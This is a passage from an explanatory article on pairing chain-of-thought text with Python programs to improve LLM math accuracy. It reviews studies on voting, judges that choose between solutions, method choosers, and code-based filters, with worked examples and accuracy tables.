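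- **A rule used in the wrong place.** The remainder of a number divided by 9 equals the remainder of its digit sum divided by 9. GPT-4o used the digit sum for division by 4 as well, where it doesn't work, and both methods gave 34 instead of 25.

More samples would not have helped with any of these, because the full vote gave the same wrong answers. Saparkhan and colleagues conclude that sampling mostly corrects random slips in arithmetic and execution, and is much less effective against misunderstandings.

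The one exception among the eight was a question about pay. Employees earn $600 a month and, after five years at the company, get a yearly raise of 10% of their initial salary. Sylvie has just completed five years, and the task is to find her annual salary after three more. GPT-4o's first text solution and first program both applied only one raise and gave $7,920. The correct answer is $9,360, because three raises of $60 bring the monthly salary to $780. The full vote gave the correct answer, so stopping early turned a right answer into a wrong one.

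### Are the program and the text really separate attempts?

In another of the eight cases, Qwen3-Coder had to read a bus timetable. Sharon boards at 11:45, which is in the third column, and the art museum's third column says 1:30. The text solution took the time from the first column, 12:15. The program consisted of a few comments and this line:

```python
ans = "12:15 P.M."
```

The model had already reached an answer and wrote it into the program. The program calculated nothing, so running it could not reveal the mistake.

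Models that reason at length before they write code may be more likely to write programs that contain an answer they have already worked out. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examined models that had to express a problem in a formal language and let software solve it. The models often worked on the solution themselves while reasoning, and some programs just contained the resulting answer. On the same 100 problems, the models did this more when writing Python than when writing in languages that only state the conditions a solution must meet.

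Programs that inherited an answer were as accurate on average as the others, with a difference of zero percentage points (95% confidence interval −9 to +7). Working on the solution first may also help with writing a program that runs. When the reasoning contained no such work, 25% of programs crashed, compared with 12% when it did.

So an inherited answer is a problem only for someone who uses the program to check a text answer. If the model first solves the bus problem in words, gets 3, and then writes a program that prints 3, a match between that program and a separate text solution is little better evidence than a match between two text solutions. The study measured accuracy, not agreement with text answers, so it is unclear how much this weakens the evidence from a match.

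### Training can make mistakes more consistent

A model that writes better programs should produce more matches, but some of the new matches may be wrong. Saparkhan and colleagues ran into this with Llama 3.2 3B, the small model that they trained on programs converted from worked text solutions. On MATH, its results were:

| | Full text vote | First match | First pair only, otherwise sample longer |
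|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| After training | 51.4% | 49.8% | 52.6% |

Before training, stopping at the first match was slightly more accurate than the text vote, but after training it was 1.6 points less accurate, a difference of eight problems out of 500. The model also stopped sooner, after 8.4 samples instead of 10.4. The version with a probability threshold did somewhat better, at 51.6% with 11.8 samples.

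Eight problems could be due to chance, but shared training data is a plausible cause. The team used the same worked solutions to train the model to write text solutions and programs. The model may therefore have learned the same ways of setting up a problem for both methods, including wrong ones.

A study from the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University found a related effect within code. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested models on families of problems that differ only in their numbers. A model that has understood the problem should write the same program for every version. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on Python solutions to GSM8K problems, and counted how many of 1,121 problems each model failed in the original and in every altered version:

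| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 20 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 158 | 203–204 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 35 | 27–28 |
| Mistral-7B, text | 216 | 221–223 |

The ranges cover two forms of training, one with the original programs and one in which typed variables replaced the names and numbers.

Training made Llama's programs more accurate overall, raising its score on the original problems from 83.6% to 88.2%. Yet the number of problems it failed in every version more than doubled. Before training, the model might get a hard problem wrong with one set of numbers and right with another. Afterwards it was more likely to get every version wrong. Zhou and colleagues read 20 of these consistent failures and found that the model sometimes repeated one error in every version and sometimes switched between a few different errors.

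Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answer. If repeated programs for one problem behave like programs for its altered versions, a trained model will agree with itself more often when it is wrong. The text results are more encouraging for combining the methods. Training on programs barely changed how consistently the models failed in text, so it didn't obviously push the text answers toward the same failures. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare the text answers with the code answers, and both models are small by current standards.

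### Wrong answer keys and false disagreements

Errors in the answer key also affect the measured accuracy of agreed answers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the altered GSM8K problems and 17% of the altered MATH problems have wrong reference answers, because of rounding, bugs and programs that no longer fit the altered question. Suppose agreed answers are right 98% of the time. If 8% of the reference answers are wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the model's, the measured accuracy is about 90%. The original benchmarks have fewer such errors, but even 1% matters when the question is whether agreed answers are right 98% or 99% of the time.

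Formatting has the opposite effect, since equal answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 can count as a mismatch. In the salary example, the text answer was "7920 dollars" and the program printed 7920.0. The software treated these as equal, but a stricter comparison would have counted a mismatch. Under the GPT-4o estimates, each false mismatch cuts the odds that an answer is safe by more than three quarters.

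False mismatches caused by formatting may have led to extra sampling on TabMWP, where answers include words, times and amounts with units. DeepSeek-R1 needed 4.5 samples there to reach a first match between text and code, slightly more than the 4.1 it needed for a clear majority in text alone. On GSM8K, matching text against code cut the number from 4.1 to 2.1. Lower accuracy in the programs may also have contributed to the extra sampling on TabMWP, where single samples averaged over the five models were 81.6% accurate for programs and 87.1% for text.

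A mismatch caused by rounding falls somewhere between a false disagreement and a real one. If a question asks for the minimum number of boxes and the calculation gives 7.2, the answer is 8, but programs often return the unrounded number. A text solution that gives 8 and a program that prints 7.2 differ only in the last step, yet a stopping rule treats them like any other mismatch. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the output automatically, the trained Llama model's average accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems rose from about 75% to 83%.

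## Can a model pick the better answer or the better method?

When text and code give different answers, something has to choose between them. In the bus problem, suppose the text solution gives 9 minutes and the program prints 3. Anyone who reads both solutions can see that the program stops at the remainder. A vote can't use that information, because it counts only the answers. A language model can read the solutions, so it might be able to tell which is right.

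### Showing a model both solutions

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in 2023. Their method works as follows:

1. The model solves the problem once in text and once in code.
2. If the two answers match, the system returns that answer.
3. If they differ, the model sees the question and both solutions as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. It names the better option and briefly explains why.
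4. The system returns the answer from the chosen solution.

The judge needs no training. Its prompt contains a few worked examples, which the team made by planting an error in one of two solutions. For the OpenAI models, the prompt shows the program but not its output, so the judge has to find a mistake in the code itself.

In the main experiments, the same model wrote both solutions and judged them, always at temperature 0. These are the results on GSM8K:

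| Model | Text | Code | With judge | Gain over the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 71.5% | 74.7% | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 95.6% | +1.0 |

The team also tried six other sets of arithmetic problems and one set of questions about dates. Across all eight datasets and three models, the judge beat the better method in 19 of 24 cases, tied in three and lost in two. Only nine of the 19 gains were at least one point.

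Asking for explanations made little difference to Codex and GPT-4. ChatGPT scored 82.6% with explanations and 81.8% without. The model writes its explanation after making its choice, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. If ChatGPT's 11-problem gain is real, it probably comes from the explanations in the worked examples.

### How good does the judge have to be?

The judge's choice matters only when exactly one of the two answers is right. Let *b* be the share of problems that only the better method solves, *c* the share that only the other method solves, and *s* the judge's success rate on these problems. Using the better method alone solves *b* of them, while the judge solves *s*(*b* + *c*). The difference is:

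gain = *s*(*b* + *c*) − *b*

This is positive only if *s* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *c*), which is also the success rate of always picking the better method without reading anything.

If the two methods are equally accurate, any judge that does better than a coin flip helps. If 20% of problems are solved only by the first method and 5% only by the second, the judge must be right on 80% of those problems to match the accuracy of always using the first method.

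| GSM8K | Codex | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Better method | Code | Text |
| Only the better method is right (*b*) | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Only the other method is right (*c*) | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Break-even point | 63% | 55% |
| Judge's success rate (*s*) | 74.8% | 72.6% |

With these figures, the formula gives gains of 3.2 points for Codex and 1.0 for GPT-4, matching the reported gains. ChatGPT is omitted because its published success rate and accuracy are slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 exceeded its break-even point by more than Codex did but gained less, because exactly one of its two methods was right on only about 74 of the 1,319 problems.

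The team also published how often each judge picked text, which lets us estimate how many correct answers each judge gained and lost. Compared with always using code, Codex's judge gained about 52 correct answers and lost about 10. Compared with always using text, GPT-4's judge gained about 21 and lost about 8.

Choosing between two text solutions worked less well than choosing between text and code. With GPT-4's two text prompts, the judge was right 58.8% of the time, just above the 56% needed to break even, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points. ChatGPT chose correctly 60.4% of the time between text and code but 52.2% of the time between two text solutions, where accuracy did not improve.

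Oracle accuracy was similar for both kinds of pair, but the judge achieved much more of the possible gain when one solution was a program. Mistakes may be easier to see when the two solutions take different forms. Each success rate is based on roughly 50 to 250 problems, so neither comparison is conclusive, but both show a difference in the same direction.

### Can a selector that is usually wrong still help?

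Zhao and colleagues also give a general formula for the gain, their Proposition 1. For a problem *x*, let *R*(*x*) be the other method's chance of being right minus the better method's chance. Let *ρ*ₓ be the probability that the selector picks whichever method is more likely to be right on that problem. Then:

combined error = error of the better method − average of |*R*(*x*)| × (*ρ*ₓ − **1**[*R*(*x*) < 0])

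The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The selector gains |*R*(*x*)| × *ρ*ₓ on a problem where the other method has the advantage, and loses |*R*(*x*)| × (1 − *ρ*ₓ) where the other method has the disadvantage. If each method either always or never solves a given problem, the formula reduces to the break-even rule.

If *R*(*x*) is close to 0 on every problem, even an excellent selector can raise accuracy only slightly. This is why Zhao and colleagues pair text reasoning with code reasoning instead of with more text reasoning.

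Their Theorem 1 shows that a selector can be much worse than a coin flip on average and still help. Let *ρ* be the average of *ρ*ₓ over all problems. For any positive number, however small, there are cases in which *ρ* is below that number and the selector still beats both methods.

For example, suppose that on each of 60 problems out of 100, text has a 51% chance of being right and code has a 50% chance. On another 20, only text is always right, and on the last 20, only code is. A selector that picks code on the first 60 and the right method on the other 40 picks the better method on only 40% of problems. Yet it gets 70 right on average, compared with 50.6 for text alone and 50 for code alone.

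The selector's mistakes barely reduce accuracy, because they all occur on problems where the two methods are almost equally accurate. The average *ρ* gives these problems the same weight as those where the choice of method determines whether the answer is correct.

The break-even rule uses a different average, taken only over the problems where exactly one answer is right. The example has about 70 such problems. The selector picks the right answer on 78% of them, well above the break-even point of 50.4%, so the rule and the theorem give the same result.

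The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. Proposition 1 implies that the gain can't exceed *ρ*, so a selector that picks the better method on 1% of problems can add at most one percentage point. The success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured are of the second kind, and the theorem doesn't justify using a judge whose rate of that kind is low.

### The order of the options

All three judges favored whichever solution came first. Zhao and colleagues found this by swapping the options on GSM8K:

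| Judge | First option | Chose text | Success rate | Change from the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Text | 71.9% | 56.7% | −1.6 |
| Codex | Code | 17.3% | about 75% | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT | Text | 89.9% | 60.4% | +1.8 |
| ChatGPT | Code | 79.7% | 54.6% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4 | Text | 60.3% | 72.6% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4 | Code | 53.4% | 63.0% | +0.5 |

When the text solution came first, Codex chose correctly less than 63% of the time, its break-even point, so using it as the judge lowered accuracy. ChatGPT preferred the text solution in either position.

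The main results use the order that worked better for each model. Averaged over both orders, the gains are about 0.8 points for Codex, 1.3 for ChatGPT and 0.8 for GPT-4. These averages are fairer estimates of the gain for a new model whose better order is unknown.

Still, in both orders, Codex chose text much more often when only text was right than when only code was. With code first, it chose text on about 39% of the problems that only text had solved and 4% of those that only code had solved. With text first, the figures were 89% and 62%. Changing the order seems to have changed its threshold for picking the second option.

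Newer systems still show position bias. In *Quantum-Inspired Trace-Augmented Evidence Selection for Reasoning over Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet answered "E" to 20 of 25 multiple-choice law questions. *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering from research literature, describes a system that picked the last of four options on 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question three times with the options rearranged, then taking a vote, raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of only four answers. None of the questions here were about mathematics.

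The same remedy is easy to apply to text and code. The system can ask the judge twice, once with each answer first, and accept the choice if it is the same both times. If it isn't, the system can use the answer from the method that is more accurate overall.

### Is the judge choosing or solving?

A judge can solve the problem itself and pick whichever answer matches its own, without comparing the two solutions. Its success rate then partly measures how good it is at mathematics.

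Zhao and colleagues had a model choose between text solutions written by ChatGPT, which were right 80.8% of the time, and programs written by Codex, which were right 71.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.2% when ChatGPT chose and to 84.4% when GPT-4 chose, a gain of 3.6 points over text alone.

But GPT-4 solves 94.6% of these problems by itself, more than the 87.8% that a perfect selector would have reached with the two weaker models' answers. Anyone with access to GPT-4 would have done better to ask it the question directly. Using a strong judge makes sense only if judging is much cheaper than solving, or if the judge is better at recognizing a correct solution than at finding one.

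Results on the law questions were similar. With Opus, Anthropic's larger model, as the judge, the system answered 72% correctly, compared with 44% for Haiku and 28% for Sonnet. Opus had scored 64% without the system, so most of the 72% came from Opus's own ability.

Weak judges may still help a little. When the two smaller Llama 2 models judged their own solutions to 600 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 15.0% to 16.2% for the 7B model and from 33.3% to 35.3% for the 13B model. These gains, about 7 and 12 problems, are small enough to be luck.

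### Does a judge add anything to a vote?

A judge can also be combined with self-consistency. Zhao and colleagues drew several pairs of solutions per problem, had the judge choose between the two solutions when their answers differed, and took a vote among the results. With 15 pairs per problem, ChatGPT scored 89.2% on GSM8K, compared with 88.3% for a vote among 40 text solutions, which used about the same number of tokens.

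A vote among 80 text samples still didn't close the gap, scoring 88.2%. With GPT-4, 15 judged pairs reached 96.8%, versus 95.8% for 15 text solutions and 95.5% for 15 programs.

This comparison doesn't include a plain vote, without a judge, among the same text solutions and programs. Saparkhan and colleagues' pooled votes beat text votes by about one point on average, though on other models and a wider set of problems. The judged vote's lead of 0.9 points is no larger than that, so it may come mostly from including code and not from the judge's decisions.

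### Choosing the method before solving

The alternative to a judge is a chooser, which picks a method after reading the question, so the system solves each problem only once. Solving every problem twice is wasteful if the question alone is enough to tell which method will work. For example, multiplying two eight-digit numbers should clearly be done with code.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HYBRIDMIND*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose which method GPT-4o should use on each problem. The options were text, code, a program followed by reasoning in words, and an outline in words followed by a program. To create the training data, they had GPT-4o attempt each problem in the MATH training set in all four ways. They labeled each problem with the method that gave the right answer, picking one at random if several did.

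| Method, on the 5,000 MATH test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always text | 77.0% |
| Always code | 62.0% |
| Vote among the four methods | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o as chooser, without training | 76.6% |
| Trained chooser, four methods | 77.5% |
| Perfect choice between text and code | 82.8% |
| Perfect choice among all four | 87.3% |

Over all subjects, the trained chooser solved 26 more problems than text alone, a gain of about 0.5 points. The 1.3-point gain given in the paper's abstract matches only the number theory problems, where accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.8%. The chooser picked text 94.1% of the time, so its accuracy could not differ much from that of text alone.

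The team also trained a chooser with only two options, text and code. Its accuracy was identical to that of text alone in all seven subjects, so the trained chooser did not improve on text alone and evidently picked text every time.

The break-even rule helps explain why. Text was right and code wrong on 20.8% of the problems, while code was right and text wrong on 5.8%. To beat text alone, a chooser would have to pick the right method on more than 78% of these problems without seeing either solution, so always picking text is sensible.

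The labels can't have helped much either. Text and code were both right on 56% of the test problems. If the training problems were similar, a large share of the labels were drawn at random and carried no information about which method was better. Han and colleagues considered labeling each method's success separately, but those labels were too unbalanced to train on.

Their results were better on FOLIO, a set of logic questions where the alternative to text reasoning was translation into formal logic. The two methods were almost equally accurate, at 70.4% and 70.8%, so the break-even point was only about 51%. Using GPT-3.5-turbo to choose between them, with two examples and a description of each method's weaknesses in its prompt, raised accuracy to 76.5%. That is 13 more correct answers on the 226-question test than the better method gave alone.

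### Do models know when they need code?

A model with a Python interpreter chooses for itself whether to write a program or reason in text. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025) examined how well a model makes this choice. They gave GPT-4o access to OpenAI's Code Interpreter and asked it to solve multiplication problems of increasing size.

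GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in words and very large numbers correctly with code. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too large for it to multiply reliably in words but not large enough to make it use code. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and made no mistakes. A more capable model may therefore make worse choices of method if it overestimates what it can do in words.

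Telling the model to use code didn't reliably fix this. In the puzzle Game 24, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals 24. When told to use code, models often wrote programs that tried a few guesses, much as they would have in text, instead of searching all the combinations.

The study then compared several ways of steering six models on 14 tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and robot planning. In one, the model rated its confidence in solving the problem with text and with code before attempting it, then used the method with the higher rating. In another, the model solved the problem both ways, then read its two solutions and merged them into a final answer. Unlike a model that only picks one solution, a model that merges them can give an answer that appears in neither.

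Merging had the highest average score of the ten approaches, 79.5 on a scale where 100 means matching the best approach on every task. Always using code scored 77.2, and always using text scored 73.9. Choosing by confidence, which meant asking a model in advance which method it trusted, scored 69.4, lower than always using either method.

On the three sets of mathematics problems closest to the usual benchmarks, merging had no clear advantage:

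| Model and problems | Text | Code | Choose by confidence | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM-HARD | 80% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, MATH geometry | 73% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, MATH counting and probability | 87% | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM-HARD | 72% | 77% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH geometry | 72% | 72% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH counting and probability | 92% | 78% | 87% | 88% |

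Merging beat the better single method in one row, tied in two and lost in three. Choosing by confidence beat the better single method in two rows and lost in four. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the steady gain that Zhao and colleagues reported on GSM8K.

In *CodeSteer*, some of the same researchers (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 37 tasks that involve calculation, logic or search, with 100 test problems each. They trained an 8B Llama model to choose between text and code for GPT-4o before it started answering. With this model choosing, GPT-4o averaged 77.9 on the same kind of scale, compared with 52.1 for text and 69.6 for code.

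Most of that success came from tasks where the type of question shows which method to use. On one multiplication task, text solved 8% of the problems and code solved all of them. The chooser got 100%, but merging the two solutions got only 68% because the model let wrong text answers override correct programs. When text almost never wins, a judge must choose correctly close to 100% of the time to break even with code alone, so any judge that sometimes sides with text will lower accuracy. Overall, merging scored 63.1 on these tasks, below code alone.

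On ordinary math problems, the chooser scored below both text and code. It scored 77% on GSM-HARD, compared with 80% for text and 83% for code. On counting and probability problems from MATH, it scored 84%, compared with 87% for text and 88% for code. With 100 problems per task, differences of three or four points could be chance. Still, the chooser had much less information to base its choice on here, because the wording of a school word problem seldom shows which method will make a mistake. The bus question, for example, contains no hint that a program will forget to subtract the remainder.

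In the full CodeSteer system, the small model checks each answer GPT-4o gives and can prompt it to try again, switch methods or write a more thorough program. This raised the average to 86.4, but many problems needed several rounds of solving. The system therefore lost the main advantage of choosing a method early, which is solving each problem only once.

### Training the solver to choose

The solver can also learn when to use code, so it doesn't need a separate chooser. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, started with training problems that each had a text solution and a version of the same solution with Python added. For each problem, they showed the model each version in turn as an example and measured how well it then did on 100 other problems. They used the scores to decide which versions to train on.

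Picking versions by the model's own results takes account of what that model is good at. The trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.5% over six mathematics benchmarks with versions picked this way, and 64.7% when GPT-4o picked them.

Xu and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' method on the same benchmarks, with each untrained base model as the judge. This allows a direct comparison of choosing before solving with choosing after, although the alternative to text here is tool-integrated reasoning rather than a single program.

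| Model | Text | Tool-integrated | Judge picks afterward | Solver trained to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2% | 67.8% | 66.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.0% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.4% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.5% | 71.6% | 68.8% | 71.7% |

The judge scored 1.7 to 2.8 points below the better single method with three of the five models. The trained solver always scored above the better single method, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Its lead over the judge doesn't prove that choosing early is better in itself, because the judges were small models that hadn't been trained to judge, and the solver may have benefited from seeing both styles of solution during training.

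Later work trains models to choose between text and code through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. *To Code or not to Code?* (2025) adjusts a math model's use of code as the model's own reasoning improves. *Beacon* (2026), which deals with questions about images, compares a group of attempts at the same question. A correct answer earns 1, or 0.25 if it used code and at least one attempt without code also succeeded.

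This reward avoids the random labels in *HYBRIDMIND* because it depends on whether code was necessary. But it also puts avoiding unnecessary code ahead of accuracy. Suppose text is right 40% of the time and code 90%. In a group where text has succeeded at least once, an attempt with code receives about 0.23 on average, compared with roughly 0.40 for text, so the reward favors the less reliable method.

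### What each approach costs

Choosing a method before solving requires one solution and, at most, a short call to a small model, while a judge requires two solutions for every problem and a further call whenever they disagree. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues report an average of 378 tokens for a text solution and 393 for a tool-integrated one, so generating both takes about 771 tokens before any call to the judge. The solver trained to choose its method used 369.

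In return, the judge's input includes the actual mistakes. On GSM8K, it captured about a third of the possible gain for Codex (3.2 of 10.0 points) and two fifths for GPT-4 (1.0 of 2.5). The four-way chooser in *HYBRIDMIND* captured about a twentieth (0.5 of 10.3). The models and benchmarks differ, but the large gap is consistent with the idea that a solution gives much more information than the question about whether the solution is correct.

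Newer models still show modest gains from this kind of extra work. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6, on competition mathematics, programming and chess puzzles. In one method, the model wrote three solutions and picked one. In two others, it revised or debated its answers. They tuned the prompts for each method under the same budget, so that a more elaborate method wouldn't win just because it had been tuned more.

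The largest average gain over a single tuned prompt on any benchmark was 4.6 points, and it used about two to four times as many tokens as a plain call. Harder problems didn't benefit more than easy ones. The results depended strongly on the model, so a judge that helps one model may not help another.

The break-even rule can be used to check this in advance on problems with known answers, but the check takes many problems when the model is good. Exactly one of GPT-4's two answers was right on only 5.6% of GSM8K problems, so a trial with 200 problems would have produced about 11 cases for rating the judge.

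## Can a program check or overrule a text answer?

A judge has to find mistakes by reading. Alternatively, a system can have a model write a program, run it, and compare the output with the text answer. The program can come from either of two sources:

- **Translation:** the model turns an existing text solution into code. If the output differs from the text answer, the system discards that solution.
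- **Solving afresh:** the model sees only the problem and writes its own program. The output can replace the text answer.

Take the text solution to the bus problem that counts 65 minutes instead of 75 and answers 7 minutes instead of 9. A translation follows the same plan but leaves the subtraction to Python:

```python
elapsed = (7 * 60 + 50) - (6 * 60 + 35)
wait = 12 - elapsed % 12
print(wait)                  # prints 9
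```

The output doesn't match the 7, so the system discards the text solution. Another text solution subtracts correctly but stops at the remainder and answers 3. The program translated from it also stops there and prints 3, so the wrong solution passes. A program written from the problem alone might include the missing step, though it might also contain the same mistake.

### Filtering solutions before a vote

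Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, used translation to clean up a vote. Their method, PROVE, has four steps:

1. A model writes 16 text solutions at temperature 0.7, each beginning with a plan.
2. A translator model receives the problem and one solution at a time, and turns each solution into a Python program.
3. The system runs the programs and keeps the solutions whose answers match the output.
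4. The most frequent answer among the remaining solutions wins. If none remain, all 16 vote.

Suppose that seven of the 16 solutions to the bus problem make the same subtraction error and give 7 minutes, six give 9, and three give 3. A plain vote returns 7. The filter removes the seven solutions with the error, so 9 wins by six votes to three. If those seven had instead stopped at the remainder and given 3, the filter would have kept them, and 3 would have won by ten votes to six.

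The team tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. These are some of the results, compared with the best plain vote among 16 samples:

| Model | GSM8K, plain vote | GSM8K, filtered | MATH-500, plain vote | MATH-500, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 59.5% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.4% | 68.1% | 8.0% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.1% | 73.0% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
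| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 83.2% | 21.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.7% | 54.8% | 58.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2% | 93.1% | 54.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 93.2% | 62.8% | 65.6% |

On GSM8K, the gain ranged from 18.2 points for Llama-2-7B to less than one point for five models, including Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B gained less partly because it had only 8% of the problems left to correct. The filter also corrected only about a tenth of its errors, compared with nearly a third of Llama-2-7B's.

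### Who wrote the programs?

The translator may explain much of the difference. Phi-3-mini wrote the programs for every model on all the benchmarks except MATH-500, where GPT-4o wrote them. With a single text solution, Llama-2-7B solves about 30% of GSM8K problems and Phi-3-mini solves 86%. The filtered vote brought Llama-2-7B to 59.5%, still far below Phi-3-mini's accuracy with one solution. GPT-4o was also stronger than any of the models it checked, scoring 77.0% on the full MATH test in Han and colleagues' experiment.

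A strong translator can correct a solution while translating it. In one of Toh and colleagues' examples, a text solution gives three zebras instead of four because it misinterprets the question, but the translated program outputs four. A faithful translation would have output three. The filter then rejects the solution because the translator corrected the error, so the gain comes partly from a second model's ability.

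In the study's fairest test, Phi-3-mini checked its own solutions, which raised its accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and by 0 to 0.5 points on the six other benchmarks where it was the translator. Phi-3-mini was already strong on these problems, so the result doesn't show how much Llama-2-7B would gain from translating its own solutions.

When the checker read solutions instead of running programs, whether checking helped depended on the model. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed only the checker and kept the solutions, prompt and decision rule the same. A stronger model improved on the vote by 3.5 to 5.9 points across three benchmarks, but a model that checked its own solutions lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points. Running a program should make self-checking less risky, because the interpreter doesn't make the model's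 arithmetic mistakes.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) built a check that small models can run themselves. When they asked Llama models to verify sums of three-digit numbers, the 1B model became much less accurate as the sums grew longer, and letting it write and run code largely fixed this. Their system first discards solutions whose calculations fail a code check, then has the same small model score the reasoning in the rest. With this system, Llama-3.2 1B outperformed Llama-3.1 8B on MATH. A larger model wrote the examples from which the small model learned to check solutions.

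### Which mistakes get through?

Toh and colleagues read 50 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.2-1B got wrong both with and without the filter:

| Type of mistake | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 20% | 0% |
| Missing step | 12% | 18% |
| Misunderstanding | 68% | 82% |

The filter eliminated calculation errors, but in these cases the new answer was also wrong. The sample contains only problems that were still answered incorrectly, so it can't show how many errors the filter corrected.

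In a seating problem from MATH, a program repeated the text solution's misunderstanding. Seven people sit at a round table, and no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may sit next to each other. Phi-3-mini's text solution counted all 720 arrangements and subtracted the 144 in which the three sit together as a block, leaving 576. But that total still includes arrangements where only two of them are neighbors. The right answer is 144: the other four people can sit in 6 ways, and the three can then take separate gaps between them in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. GPT-4o translated the flawed solution into a program line by line, and the program also gives 576.

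The filter does better when the plan is sound. Another MATH problem asks for the minimum of (*x* + 5)(*x* + 2)/(*x* + 1) for positive *x*. Phi-3-mini got the derivative wrong and answered 10. The translated program calculated the derivative with SymPy, which leads to the correct minimum of 9, so the filter could reject the text solution.

### A filter can also discard right answers

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar filter, CoTnPoT, in *Improving LLM Reasoning Through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*. They sampled 64 or 100 text solutions per problem, had DeepSeek-V2-Chat-Lite translate each into code, and removed those whose answers didn't match the code's output. The filter worked with either a trained scorer to rank the remaining solutions or a plain vote among them.

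The filter's benefit also shrank with stronger models. On GSM8K, filtering raised the plain vote from about 54% to 67% for a Llama-2-7B model trained on the benchmark, but only from 95.2% to 95.5% for Llama-3-70B. On MATH-500, it raised Gemma-7B from about 24% to 36% and Llama-3-70B from about 59% to 61%. When the trained scorer was already in use, adding the filter lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 50.8% to 50.0% for Phi-3-14B and from 46.6% to 46.4%, a difference of one problem, for a version of Mistral-7B.

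Both teams measured how often right and wrong solutions pass their filters:

| | PROVE | CoTnPoT |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions that pass | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 33.9% | 20.3% |

These rates make a mismatch much stronger evidence than a match. With PROVE, a match multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 97.3/33.9, or about 3. A mismatch divides them by 66.1/2.7, or about 24. For CoTnPoT, the factors are about 4 and 8. A match is weak evidence that a solution is right because so many wrong solutions also match.

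The same numbers give an idea of what a filter does to a set of samples. If 30% of the solutions are right, the share among those that pass PROVE's filter is:

0.30 × 0.973 / (0.30 × 0.973 + 0.70 × 0.339) = 55%

If 90% of answers are right before filtering, the share rises to 96% afterward. But strong models gained less than a point on GSM8K, probably because voting already corrects isolated arithmetic slips, the mistakes translation catches best. The wrong answers that win a strong model's vote are more often shared misreadings, which the filter doesn't remove.

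The filter also discards correct solutions more often on some problems than on others. CoTnPoT rejected only about 10% of correct solutions overall, but for Llama-3-70B on MATH-500, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from about 87% to 76%. So the filter removed every correct solution on about one problem in nine, which would hardly ever happen if it rejected solutions at random. Some problems are probably hard for the translator to express in code.

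A less drastic option is to give rejected solutions less weight in a vote. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Aojun Zhou, Ke Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system in which GPT-4 checked its own answers with code. Weighted voting beat plain voting as long as answers that passed the check counted for more than uncertain ones, and uncertain ones counted for at least as much as rejected ones.

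### When the right answer is missing

Translation can change which text answer is chosen, but it can't supply an answer that no text solution gave. In Ma and Zhang's experiment on contest problems, the text vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 text solutions in 87.7%. The right answer was therefore present in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Even a perfect filter or judge would have left more than half of the wrong votes uncorrected.

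A program written from the problem alone can supply a new answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang therefore count two kinds of change. A rescue turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression turns a right answer into a wrong one. An override is any replacement of the vote's answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Then:

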